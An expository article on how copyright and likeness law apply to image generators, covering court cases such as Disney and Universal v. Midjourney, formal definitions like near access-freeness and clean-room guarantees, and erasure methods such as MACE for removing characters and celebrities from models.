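In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court in China found that a company running an AI service had infringed copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan and ordered the company to take measures such as keyword filtering, so that ordinary prompts about Ultraman would not produce similar pictures. It refused to order the deletion of Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model.

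### What CommonCanvas could have deleted

A developer can work on the training data instead, but CommonCanvas, the model from the first section, still drew Mickey Mouse without learning from any unlicensed pictures of him. Bogen and colleagues print one of the personal photographs that contain Mickey next to a picture the model generated from the prompt "Mickey Mouse", and say that such outputs could be judged substantially similar to him.

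The photographs were licensed, but a Disney World visitor who photographs a character can license only their own rights in the photograph, not Disney's rights in the character. The developers could have deleted more, though any broader deletion has drawbacks.

| Delete | What could still teach the model Mickey | Lawful material lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with no licence | Visitors' licensed photographs | Pictures that developers may be entitled to use under fair use |
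| Also pictures with "Mickey" in the caption | Photographs with captions like "family at a theme park" | Holiday photographs that people chose to share |
| Also every picture in which he is visible | Pictures that the detector misses, such as those with a toy in the background | Many scenes of parks, parades, shops and children's bedrooms |
| Also all cartoon mice | Perhaps separate pictures of round ears, gloves and shorts | Every other illustrator's mouse |

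CommonCanvas, in the second row, is an imperfect example of a model without unlicensed material, since some information may have come in through the model that captioned its photographs. Most of the photographs had no usable captions, so the developers had another model, BLIP-2, write them. BLIP-2 had learned from ordinary captioned web pictures, and it is probably how the name "Mickey Mouse" became attached to some of the photographs.

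The third row is probably the most defensible way to stop the model drawing Mickey. But it requires a good Mickey detector, and missing a few hundred photographs might be enough for the model to draw him anyway. It also removes pictures that don't infringe copyright. The fourth row covers much more than Disney owns. Bogen and colleagues expect that preventing a model from drawing a mouse too similar to Mickey might require this kind of loss, including other cartoon mice or rodents.

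If a model like CommonCanvas, trained without the plaintiff's work, still draws the character, a company might also argue that the output was an independent creation. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies and derivative works may remain in the data, as the photographs did. A difference between models trained with and without the work doesn't prove that the missing work caused it either, because two training runs on exactly the same data can give noticeably different pictures.

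### Replacing a character halfway through a picture

The method in *Erase but Preserve*, by Li, Fu and colleagues, changes neither the training data nor the model. When a prompt contains a listed name, the generator starts with the original prompt. The program measures how much the layout changes from step to step, and once the layout settles, it replaces the name's vector with the learned anchor vector described in an earlier section. In one example, this happened about 28% of the way through generation.

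Li, Fu and colleagues tested the method on 80 animation characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 pictures of each. Their accuracy score is the percentage of pictures in which a vision-language model still identifies the character, so lower is better. They used two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-3. A second score, SSIM, measures how much of the original picture's structure remains and equals 1 for identical pictures.

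| Method | LLaVA-1.5 identifies the character | BLIP-3 identifies the character | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 66.9% | 64.7% | 1 |
| Negative prompt | 11.1% | 11.5% | 0.384 |
| TraSCE, a refined negative prompt | 9.5% | 5.7% | 0.347 |
| Anchor, swapped in after the layout settles | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.467 |
| Anchor, used from the first step | 3.0% | 1.7% | 0.319 |

The main version of the method suppressed characters better than the negative prompts and changed the rest of the picture less. It also worked on Z-Image, a newer generator, where the two models still identified 7.9% and 7.1% of characters. The learned anchors also improved some other erasure methods. With ESD, LLaVA-1.5's identification rate fell from 36.0% to 13.6%, but with MACE it rose from 9.0% to 17.5%.

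These are good results for suppression, but the score measures recognition by two programs. The programs identified only about two-thirds of the unedited pictures, which suggests that they miss some characters or that the generator draws some badly. Even at 6%, LLaVA-1.5 recognised the character in about 480 of the 8,000 test pictures. Recognition is also not the same as infringement, since the court allowed *The Greatest American Hero* even though almost everyone who watched it would have thought of Superman. Conversely, an unrecognised figure could have the pose and composition of a protected picture, because the method deliberately keeps a layout that the model drew in response to the character's name.

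The method's adjustable strength works by blending two vectors. If $e_{\text{anchor}}$ and $e_{\text{target}}$ are the vectors for the anchor and the character, the generator uses

$$e' = e_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha\,(e_{\text{target}} - e_{\text{anchor}})$$

where $\alpha = 0$ is full replacement and $\alpha = 1$ is none. Minnie Mouse became recognisable at a low setting, while Stitch, the blue alien from *Lilo & Stitch*, needed a much higher one. No single value of $\alpha$ could therefore stand for "similar enough to infringe", even if courts judged by recognition. And the method acts only when the prompt contains a term on its list. "Videogame, plumber" would get past it unless the developer listed those words, in which case people who wanted some other plumber would get the anchor too.

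### The studios' case against Midjourney

The main US test of these issues is the studios' lawsuit against Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles. In June 2025, Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) called Midjourney's image service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. Warner Bros. sued a few months later, and the court has since joined the two cases. Most earlier suits against AI developers focused on training. The studios also object to the copying of films and artwork for training, but they focus on the images users receive, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) points out.

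The studios say that Midjourney could easily reject prompts that ask for their characters and screen finished pictures for infringement, since it already blocks some violence and nudity. Both measures would be suppression and would leave the model unchanged. Rejecting prompts would also miss some cases. According to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, a summary of the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, the studios allege that a bare prompt can produce a protected character without identifying it.

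Midjourney (2025) relies first on fair use in its answer to the complaint. It says that its models learn general patterns from billions of pictures and do not memorise individual artworks, and it cites two 2025 rulings that described the training of language models as highly transformative. This argument is weaker for characters than for training in general because of the Snoopy problem. A model that has learned a general pattern for Darth Vader can reliably produce infringing pictures of him without having memorised any frame of *Star Wars*. A court could therefore accept Midjourney's defence of training and still find that the pictures of Vader infringe.

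Midjourney also says that it cannot know whether a picture infringes unless the copyright owner complains and Midjourney learns how someone is using the picture. It mentions fan art, experiments with ideas, and social commentary as legitimate reasons to draw famous characters. This is partly right, because a filter can't determine a picture's purpose. But a filter can detect a clear picture of Vader. Midjourney admits that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works, but denies that the law requires any.

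The direct infringement claim depends partly on whether Midjourney or the user makes the copy, and Midjourney says its service creates pictures only at users' direction. If the court agrees, the studios will need their secondary claim, that Midjourney is responsible for what its users do. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. In July Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that a provider isn't liable merely because some users exploit the service to infringe, and that the studios haven't alleged affirmative encouragement.

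Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios reply that Cox still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement. Their complaint could support such a claim, since it describes a public gallery on Midjourney's website where a search for "Yoda" or "Shrek" brought up pictures of the character, sometimes with the prompts that produced them. The lack of a filter would probably not be enough alone, because in MGM v. Grokster (2005), a file-sharing case, the Supreme Court treated it as evidence of bad intent only in combination with other evidence.

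The rulings so far concern evidence. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. The order covered only AI used for pictures and videos aimed at consumers, according to Сизов, and Midjourney challenged that limit in July 2026.

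On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge approved an agreement on Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) explains that Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the data, including captions, for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios should then be able to count the pictures of Vader in the training data, and perhaps see how many came from films and how many from fans. In mid-October the motion on contributory infringement was still pending, and the court had not decided whether fair use applies.

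### Lawful pictures of the same characters

Blocking a character blocks every use of it, including uses that need no permission, such as some parodies. Bogen and colleagues say that none of the methods they describe can distinguish a transformative fair use from a copy that replaces the original, and that courts also struggle with the distinction. In 1978 Disney won a case against the Air Pirates, a group of cartoonists whose underground comics showed Mickey Mouse taking drugs and having sex. The appeals court held that they had copied more of Mickey's appearance than their parody needed. A parody that copied less of his appearance might have been lawful, but an erasure method would remove both versions.

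Erasing a character from a model also affects the character's owner and licensees. Midjourney says that dozens of its subscribers have email addresses at the studios, and that the studios or their agents made some of the pictures in the complaint. If that's true, an employee sketching ideas for an authorised Marvel film could no longer generate Iron Man. A company using a filter could exempt approved accounts, but a permanent edit to a shared model applies to every user.

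Some character names are not exclusive to anyone. The Disney and Universal complaint includes gallery searches for "Aladdin" and "Little Mermaid". Disney owns its own versions of these characters, but Aladdin comes from a much older folk tale and the mermaid from Hans Christian Andersen's 1837 story. Filtering for the red hair and green tail of Disney's Ariel would match Disney's rights more closely than filtering for the words, which would block someone illustrating Andersen's story.

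Copyright expiry causes the same problem within a single character. Li, Fu and colleagues count Winnie the Pooh and Minnie Mouse among their copyrighted characters, but in the United States anyone may now use the bear from A. A. Milne's 1926 book and the Minnie of *Steamboat Willie*. The 1928 Mickey is also free to use, although trademark law still restricts uses that might make people think a product comes from Disney. A method that replaces the words "Mickey Mouse" removes the 1928 version along with the later ones.

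A developer could allow prompts that mention *Steamboat Willie*, but the model was probably trained on far more pictures of the modern Mickey and may add features from later films. To offer only the public-domain version, the developer would need a model that can draw it without them, and would have to update the list of permitted features every January as more films lose their copyright.

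## Attempts to define copying mathematically

Before erasing Mickey Mouse from an image model, a developer has to know that the character needs protection. Some computer scientists have looked for a guarantee against copying that would cover every work in the training data. This requires a definition of copying that a computer can apply, which the courts' test of substantial similarity does not provide.

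### Near access-freeness

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak start from the rule that a copyright owner must show the defendant had access to the work. They compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without the work. If the two models behave almost identically, access to the work made little difference. They call this property near access-freeness.

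Let $C$ be a protected work and $x$ a prompt. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the real model answers the prompt with picture $y$, and $\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the safe model. The real model is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work, prompt and picture it can produce,

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

The number $k$ counts bits, and each extra bit lets the real model be twice as likely as before to produce a given picture. Let $V_C$ be the set of all pictures that a court would find too similar to $C$. Adding up their probabilities gives

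$$p(V_C \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(V_C \mid x)$$

Suppose $k = 10$ and the safe model's probability of producing something too similar by accident is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. The real model's probability is then at most $2^{10} \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. This calculation doesn't require a definition of similarity, as long as an accidental match is very unlikely.

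### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computing power. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves and train a model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. The combined model gives each picture the lower of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to one:

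$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the lower probabilities, which measures how much the two half-models agree. The combined model is at most $1/Z(x)$ times as likely as either half-model to produce any given picture, so $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z(x))$ for the prompt $x$.

In their example, each half-model has memorised a different picture and produces it half the time.

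| Output | First model | Second model | Lower probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of picture A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of picture B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both half-models copy constantly, but the combined model never does. $Z$ is 0.5, so $k$ is 1.

The probability of a finished picture in a diffusion model is hard to calculate, so the experiment used a variant. A model trained on all the data generates a picture, and the program rejects it if the steps that led to it were more than $2^k$ times as likely under that model as under either half-model. Vyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, after adding many copies of two extra pictures. With $k = 500$, the program rejected 3.5% of the generated pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy.

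A limit of 500 bits still keeps the probability of an exact copy tiny, because they estimate that a safe model would produce an exact copy of one of these pictures with a probability of only about $2^{-7680}$. The limit may give no protection against looser resemblances, which a safe model is much more likely to produce by accident. The experiment also put all the copies of one added picture in one half of the data and all the copies of the second picture in the other half, which a developer can do only after identifying the works that need protection.

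### A character in both halves

After deduplication, the training set in the Snoopy problem still had 4,001 different pictures of him. A random split would put about 2,000 in each half, and both models would learn to draw him. Suppose each model draws Snoopy half the time when the prompt is "a cartoon beagle", and the two otherwise agree. The lower of their two probabilities for Snoopy is then 0.5, $Z$ is 1 and $k$ is 0. The combined model has the best possible $k$ but still draws Snoopy half the time.

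The mathematics is correct, but neither half-model is safe. In the earlier case with $k = 10$, the bound reaches 100% when the "safe" model draws Snoopy about once in a thousand attempts.

Vyas and colleagues also consider works that appear more than once in the training data. If a work appears in at most $m$ pictures, they split the data into $m + 1$ parts and train a model on each, so that at least one part doesn't contain the work. For Snoopy, that means 4,002 models. With two billion training pictures, each model would learn from only about 500,000. They also suggest keeping related works in the same part, but for characters this requires a reliable detector, as deleting Mickey from CommonCanvas did. Their definition treats $C$ as a single work, which suits a painting better than a character that appears in thousands of files.

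*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies near access-freeness to language models without splitting the data. Its safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method blends the safe model's predictions with those of a stronger model trained on unfiltered text, and limits how far the blend can move from the safe model's predictions. In tests with 16 copyrighted novels, this closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the two models. For images, the nearest equivalent to the safe model would be one like CommonCanvas, which still draws Mickey Mouse, so staying close to it wouldn't prevent images of him.

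He and colleagues also mainly limit the average of the log ratio, not its maximum, although their guarantee extends to the maximum. Limiting the average is a much weaker constraint. With $k = 10$ and a safe-model probability of $2^{-40}$, a model could copy about 27% of the time and still have an average below 10 bits, because its other outputs bring the average down. Limiting the maximum kept the probability of copying to one in a billion.

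### The comparison with privacy

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, a standard guarantee that a training method's result depends very little on any one item of data. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one item, and $M$ is the training method, then for every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. Developers usually achieve this by adding noise during training. Near access-freeness needs no added noise and restricts only what the model produces. Vyas and colleagues argue that this suits copyright better, since leaking a few bits of a medical record can be a serious breach of privacy, but a few bits of a picture are unlikely to infringe.

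*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) replies that both guarantees are still too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. They are too strict because copyright law lets people borrow facts, ideas, expired works and sometimes even protected expression. Expired works are the easiest to handle, since a developer can leave them off the list of protected works, but ideas are harder. If Saul Steinberg's New Yorker cover were the only map of its kind in the training data, the combined model would suppress the idea of the map along with his drawing.

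The guarantees are too lenient when one work contains expression from another. In the 2023 Supreme Court case Warhol v. Goldsmith, the photographer Lynn Goldsmith had allowed Andy Warhol to base one illustration on her portrait of the singer Prince, but he made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's versions could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph without being trained on the photograph itself.

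Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that it is difficult to allow lawful borrowing by designing a better safe model. Suppose the safe model for Mickey Mouse is trained on images of him but draws only lawful parodies. The real model must also stay close to the safe models for every other work. If one of those was trained without images of Mickey, it will almost never draw the parodies, so the real model can't draw them often either. All the safe models would need to be trained on images of Mickey, which defeats much of the purpose of having separate ones.

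Near access-freeness can make a model less likely to produce a picture similar to a protected work, but it doesn't provide a legal excuse when one appears. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) accepts an objection by the legal scholars and computer scientists Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. A defendant whose model trained on the work had access to it, whatever some other model would have done.

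The guarantee also doesn't cover the model itself. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the combined model may contain a full description of its training data. That leaves open the artists' claim that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) considers whether a model is a copy especially important for models that anyone can download. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that extracting a work from a model doesn't prove that the model holds a copy. Its analogy is an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. The file contains all the information in the document but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read it.

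### Tainted models

Cohen thinks that nobody seriously proposes to reduce copyright to privacy. He accepts that any formula will be wrong in some cases, and prefers one that is too strict, because a formula that lets copies through can't guarantee that a picture isn't a copy. This preference is reasonable for a user who wants reassurance, but less convincing if a company uses the formula as a filter, since its customers would lose lawful pictures.

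His main criticism is that near access-freeness is too lenient even when every work appears only once. He constructs a model that stores each training picture under a description of its unprotected ideas and returns the picture when a prompt matches the description. The model would return Steinberg's cover if asked for a map of a New Yorker's short-sighted view of the world.

Combining two such models doesn't prevent copying. Suppose the first half of the training data contains the cover, so the first model returns it with certainty, while the second model returns it with probability $2^{-40}$. The lower of the two probabilities for each image is $2^{-40}$ for the cover and zero for everything else, because the first model never produces anything else. Rescaling then raises the cover's probability to 1. This is consistent with the theorem because $k$ depends on the prompt. Here $k$ is 40,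 so the upper bound on the cover's probability is $2^{40} \times 2^{-40} = 1$.

A fixed $k$ would rule this out, but users can send more than one prompt. Cohen builds another model that reveals up to $k$ bits of its training data with each answer, measured against a safe model that outputs only coin flips. With $k = 10$, a user could recover a one-megabyte picture in about 800,000 prompts. Cohen calls models like these "tainted" because a user can get a copy of a work without knowing anything about its expression beforehand.

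These models are contrived, and Cohen says near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. But he describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model with this kind of protection. The attack prompts produced an infringing picture 8.5% of the time, and repeated attempts raised the success rate to 77%. Their version of the protection differed somewhat from the original, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence, not proof.

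### The clean room

Cohen's replacement is named after clean-room design, in which engineers who have never seen a product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. For each protected work, he imagines retraining the model without that work or anything derived from it. A user is "$\beta$-blameless" if they have at most a $\beta$ chance of using that model to produce something too similar to the missing work, or to any other protected work that the training data gives no access to. A training method is "$(\kappa, \beta)$-clean" if every $\beta$-blameless user has at most a $\kappa$ chance of copying any protected work with the real model. The $\kappa$ limit applies to the whole exchange between the user and the model, including repeated prompts.

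Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. If $N$ is the number of protected works that the dataset gives access to, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\beta + N\delta$$

Cohen takes $\varepsilon = 5$ and $N = 200{,}000$. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk of copying, while Stephen King might want one in a billion for his next novel. With $\delta = 0$, the formula requires a $\beta$ of about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for the toast and $3 \times 10^{-17}$ for the novel. Cohen gives $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, apparently because he left out the factor of $e^5$, which is about 148. He guesses that a careful user could achieve a $\beta$ of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$, which may be low enough for the toast but not for the novel.

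A golden dataset could contain at most one picture of Snoopy. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch, but thinks one with tens of thousands of items would be feasible for fine-tuning an existing model. Fine-tuning on it would do little to protect Snoopy if the existing model could already draw him. Also, nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

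Cohen makes a more practical proposal about who should pay for infringement. The developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and experts could count how often it appeared. For famous characters, the developer would almost always pay. Cohen presents this as a better policy than current US law, under which users may be liable even for accidental copying.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, applies a similar "what if" test to single outputs. Under this test, an output violates a work if the model could generate it from the full training set but not from the same set without that work. The test also fails for Snoopy, because deleting any one of his 4,001 pictures would leave 4,000 others to learn from, so an infringing drawing might violate none of them.

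### Measuring similarity and originality

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, compare two particular works and need no generative model. They ask how much easier it is to describe the accused work with the original at hand. In a lawsuit, the owner would write the shortest program they can that produces the accused work using the original. The defendant would write the shortest one that does so without the original's protected parts. The cost of a program is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time, which discourages brute-force searches. The similarity score is

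$$\text{cost without the original} - \text{cost with the original}$$

If the two programs are 50,000 and 5,000 bits long, for example, access to the original shortens the program by 45,000 bits, which suggests heavy copying. Both programs can use the unprotected material without adding to their length, so shared facts and ideas don't raise the score. In a 1971 case about jewelled bee pins, both programs could use the size and shape of the bee, which largely determined where the jewels went. The score was close to zero, and the court had found no infringement.

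Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that this approach overlooks the line between ideas and expression. That seems unfair, since Scheffler and colleagues ask the court to draw that line before the comparison begins. But this leaves much of the hardest work to the court rather than the formula. The formula also sets no score above which a work infringes, and nobody can calculate the theoretical minimum cost in general. In all six court cases that Scheffler and colleagues work through, the copyright owner lost on the disputed point, so the cases show that the score can be low when it should be, but not that it rises when a court finds infringement.

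Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024), in *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, use Stable Diffusion to measure originality. They search for vectors that can replace words in a prompt and make the model reproduce a given picture. The more vectors the model needs, the more original they consider the picture. They tested this on models trained only on coloured shapes. Images common in the training data usually needed one vector, rare ones two or three, and missing ones four or five.

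The results for real pictures were less consistent. On a scale where lower means a closer match, the score for an original picture of a house fell from 0.71 with one word to 0.32 with five, but the score for an original artwork fell only from 0.63 to 0.52.

The main problem for copyright is that this measures how familiar a picture is to the model. *The Starry Night* needs only one word because it is famous, although Van Gogh's composition was highly original. Snoopy would probably count as unoriginal for the same reason, and the most copied characters would appear to deserve the least protection, even though fame doesn't end a copyright. The 2026 paper by Haviv and colleagues makes a related point about characters, which can gain protection as their creators develop them.

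Visual measures can also miss what a picture is for. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that Warhol's version of Goldsmith's photograph looked distinctive, but the Supreme Court did not consider it transformative because it served the same commercial purpose.

### Fair use and licences

The four main definitions cover different parts of an infringement claim.

| Definition | Access | Similarity | Ideas and originality |
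|---|---|---|---|
| Near access-freeness | Compares the model with one that never saw the work | Limits the chance of a similar output | Left out |
| Clean room | Also removes works derived from the original | Uses the court's judgement | Left to the court |
| Description length | Left to the court | Measures it | The court removes unprotected parts first |
| Number of invented words | Left out | Left out | Measures familiarity in place of originality |

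None of these methods directly accounts for fair use or licences, but the one that combines two half-models could be adapted. It suppresses whatever only one half has learned, so a developer could preserve licensed works and works whose copyright has expired by training both halves on them. The developer would still need to check those works for characters like Mickey Mouse.

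## The likeness of real people

A generated picture can be unlawful because of who it depicts, even if it copies no existing photograph. In likeness cases, courts compare the picture with a person rather than with an earlier work, as they would in copyright cases. Concept erasure seems well suited to removing celebrities' faces, since image models have learned thousands of them and a celebrity's name usually produces one face. But the law also protects people whose faces no model has learned, and in some places it protects celebrities even when their faces don't appear.

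### What counts as a likeness

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code is one of the best-known likeness statutes in the United States. A company that knowingly uses someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising, without permission, owes that person at least $750. Private people have this right as well as celebrities. A photograph counts if a viewer could reasonably recognise the person with the naked eye.

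California's courts also recognise a broader right that isn't in the statute. In the 1980s Bette Midler declined to sing in a television commercial for Ford, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. In Midler v. Ford (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that section 3344 didn't apply, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. But Midler could still sue, because the agency had deliberately imitated a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

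White v. Samsung (1992) extended this to pictures. A Samsung advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show Vanna White co-hosted. The Ninth Circuit agreed with Samsung that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but it let her claim go to a jury on the theory that Samsung had used her identity. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the decision gave celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them.

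Tennessee updated its law in 2024 with the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission. This probably excludes a general image generator but could include an add-on that draws a particular actress.

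In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas, meaning realistic but false depictions of a person. It wanted the law to protect everyone, famous or not, and to penalise people who knowingly distribute a replica rather than those who only make one. The Office advised against extending the law to artistic style.

### Two bills that are not yet law

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create such a federal right. It covers a computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual", living or dead. Samsung's robot would almost certainly fall outside this definition because it doesn't look realistically like White. The bill is therefore narrower than California law in this respect and closer to what an image classifier can check.

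Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz asked whether the bill might apply to satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, and he offered to keep working on it with Blackburn.

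Denmark's government announced in 2025 that it would amend copyright law to give people a right over their own faces and voices. A bill followed in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill would stop people from sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. As of 8 October, parliament still had to approve it, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

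### News, satire and permission

California's statute exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, and political campaigns. The NO FAKES bill has more exceptions. It would allow a replica in a news report if the replica is relevant to the story, and in a documentary or biography unless viewers would wrongly think that the person took part. It would also allow genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. None of the bill's exceptions would apply to sexually explicit replicas.

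Erasing a senator from a model would block satire along with fraud, just as erasing a character would block parody. The satire exception partly answers Cruz's objection, but a website that receives a complaint would have to judge quickly whether a video is satire, and taking it down would often be the safest choice. Trendacosta (2026), writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, says the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the sponsors have added a counter-notice procedure to protect users' speech.

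A licence granted during a person's life could last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For someone under 18, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the licence. A film made under a licence could stay in circulation after the licence ends, but a new replica would need new permission. As with Disney's character licence, a developer would have to track these terms outside the model.

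The bill doesn't require developers to erase real people from their models. It penalises people who publish unauthorised replicas, and it exempts the maker of a general tool from liability for what users publish. The maker loses the exemption if the tool's main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, if it has little other commercial use, or if the maker knowingly promotes it for that purpose. The maker of a general image model would probably qualify for the exemption even if the model could draw every actor in Hollywood. Erasure might still be good practice, and it could reduce complaints to a company that publishes its users' pictures.

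### How MACE erases a celebrity

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method intended to erase up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. Later papers regularly treat it as the leading baseline for erasing celebrities. The method has three stages, all of which change the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers.

The first stage deals with the words around the name. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "Bill Clinton smiling" the vector for "smiling" carries traces of Clinton. So does the marker that ends the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for this end marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore looks for a new matrix $W'$ that minimises

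$$\sum_i \lVert W' e_i^f - W e_i^g \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j \lVert W' e_j^p - W e_j^p \rVert^2$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $e_i^f$ is the vector for a word like "smiling" in a prompt with the name, and $e_i^g$ is the vector for the same word when something generic, such as "a person", replaces the name. The vectors $e_j^p$ come from captions of everyday pictures, and the second sum keeps the model's response to them steady. As in UCE, the closed-form edit from an earlier section, this least-squares problem has an exact solution. UCE redirects the name, whereas this stage leaves the name alone and removes its traces from the other words in the prompt.

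The second stage trains a small adapter for each person, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The adapter adds a correction to the matrix in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$\hat{W} = W' + BD$$

If $W'$ is 768 by 320, it has 245,760 entries. With an inner dimension of 4, $B$ and $D$ have only 4,352 between them, so training a separate adapter for each of 100 people is cheap. The original model first generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks where the person is in each. The program adds noise to the pictures, feeds them to the model, and adjusts $B$ and $D$ to minimise

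$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_l \lVert A^i_{t,l} \odot M \rVert^2$$

where $S$ is the set of words in the name, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention map for word $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ is the marked region. After 50 updates, the words "Bill Clinton" have much less influence on the part of the picture where Clinton would appear.

The choice of step matters because people share names. Early in generation, when the grid is nearly all noise, a portrait of Bill Clinton is a vague outline that could still become Bill Murray or anyone else. Editing those early steps would affect everyone called Bill. MACE therefore trains mostly on later steps, between 400 and 200 on a scale that runs down from 1,000 to 0. Lu and colleagues pick steps with a formula that selects step 300 about 147 times as often as step 500.

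The third stage combines the adapters. Adding them together as a weighted average makes them interfere with one another, so MACE solves for one final matrix $W^*$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_j \lVert W^* e_{ij}^f - (W' + B_i D_i)\, e_{ij}^f \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \lVert W^* e_j^p - W e_j^p \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small when $W^*$ processes the words in each person's prompts as that person's own adapter would. The second sum again preserves how the model processes ordinary captions. This problem also has an exact solution, and the finished model is no larger than the original.

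### What the celebrity classifier counted

Lu and colleagues tested MACE with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source program that identifies famous faces. They chose 200 celebrities whom the program recognised in more than 99% of the original model's portraits, erased 100 of them from the model, and kept the other 100 for comparison. With the full method, the program recognised the erased people in 4.3% of pictures and the retained people in 84.6%.

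They also left out parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Version of MACE | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters averaged, trained on all steps equally | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Adapters combined by formula, trained on all steps equally | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full method | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the adapters removed almost everyone, including most of the people it should have kept. Concentrating on the later steps improved both scores, which supports Lu and colleagues' explanation of when a face acquires its identity. The full method still lost about 15 points on people it was not asked to erase.

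A low score for the erased people can have several causes. The models edited with ESD, the retraining method from an earlier section, often produced pictures without a recognisable face, which couldn't count as pictures of Bill Clinton. The test also counts only the program's first guess. If an edited model drew a slightly altered Clinton and the program guessed another politician first, the picture would count as a successful erasure, even though most Americans would probably still recognise Clinton.

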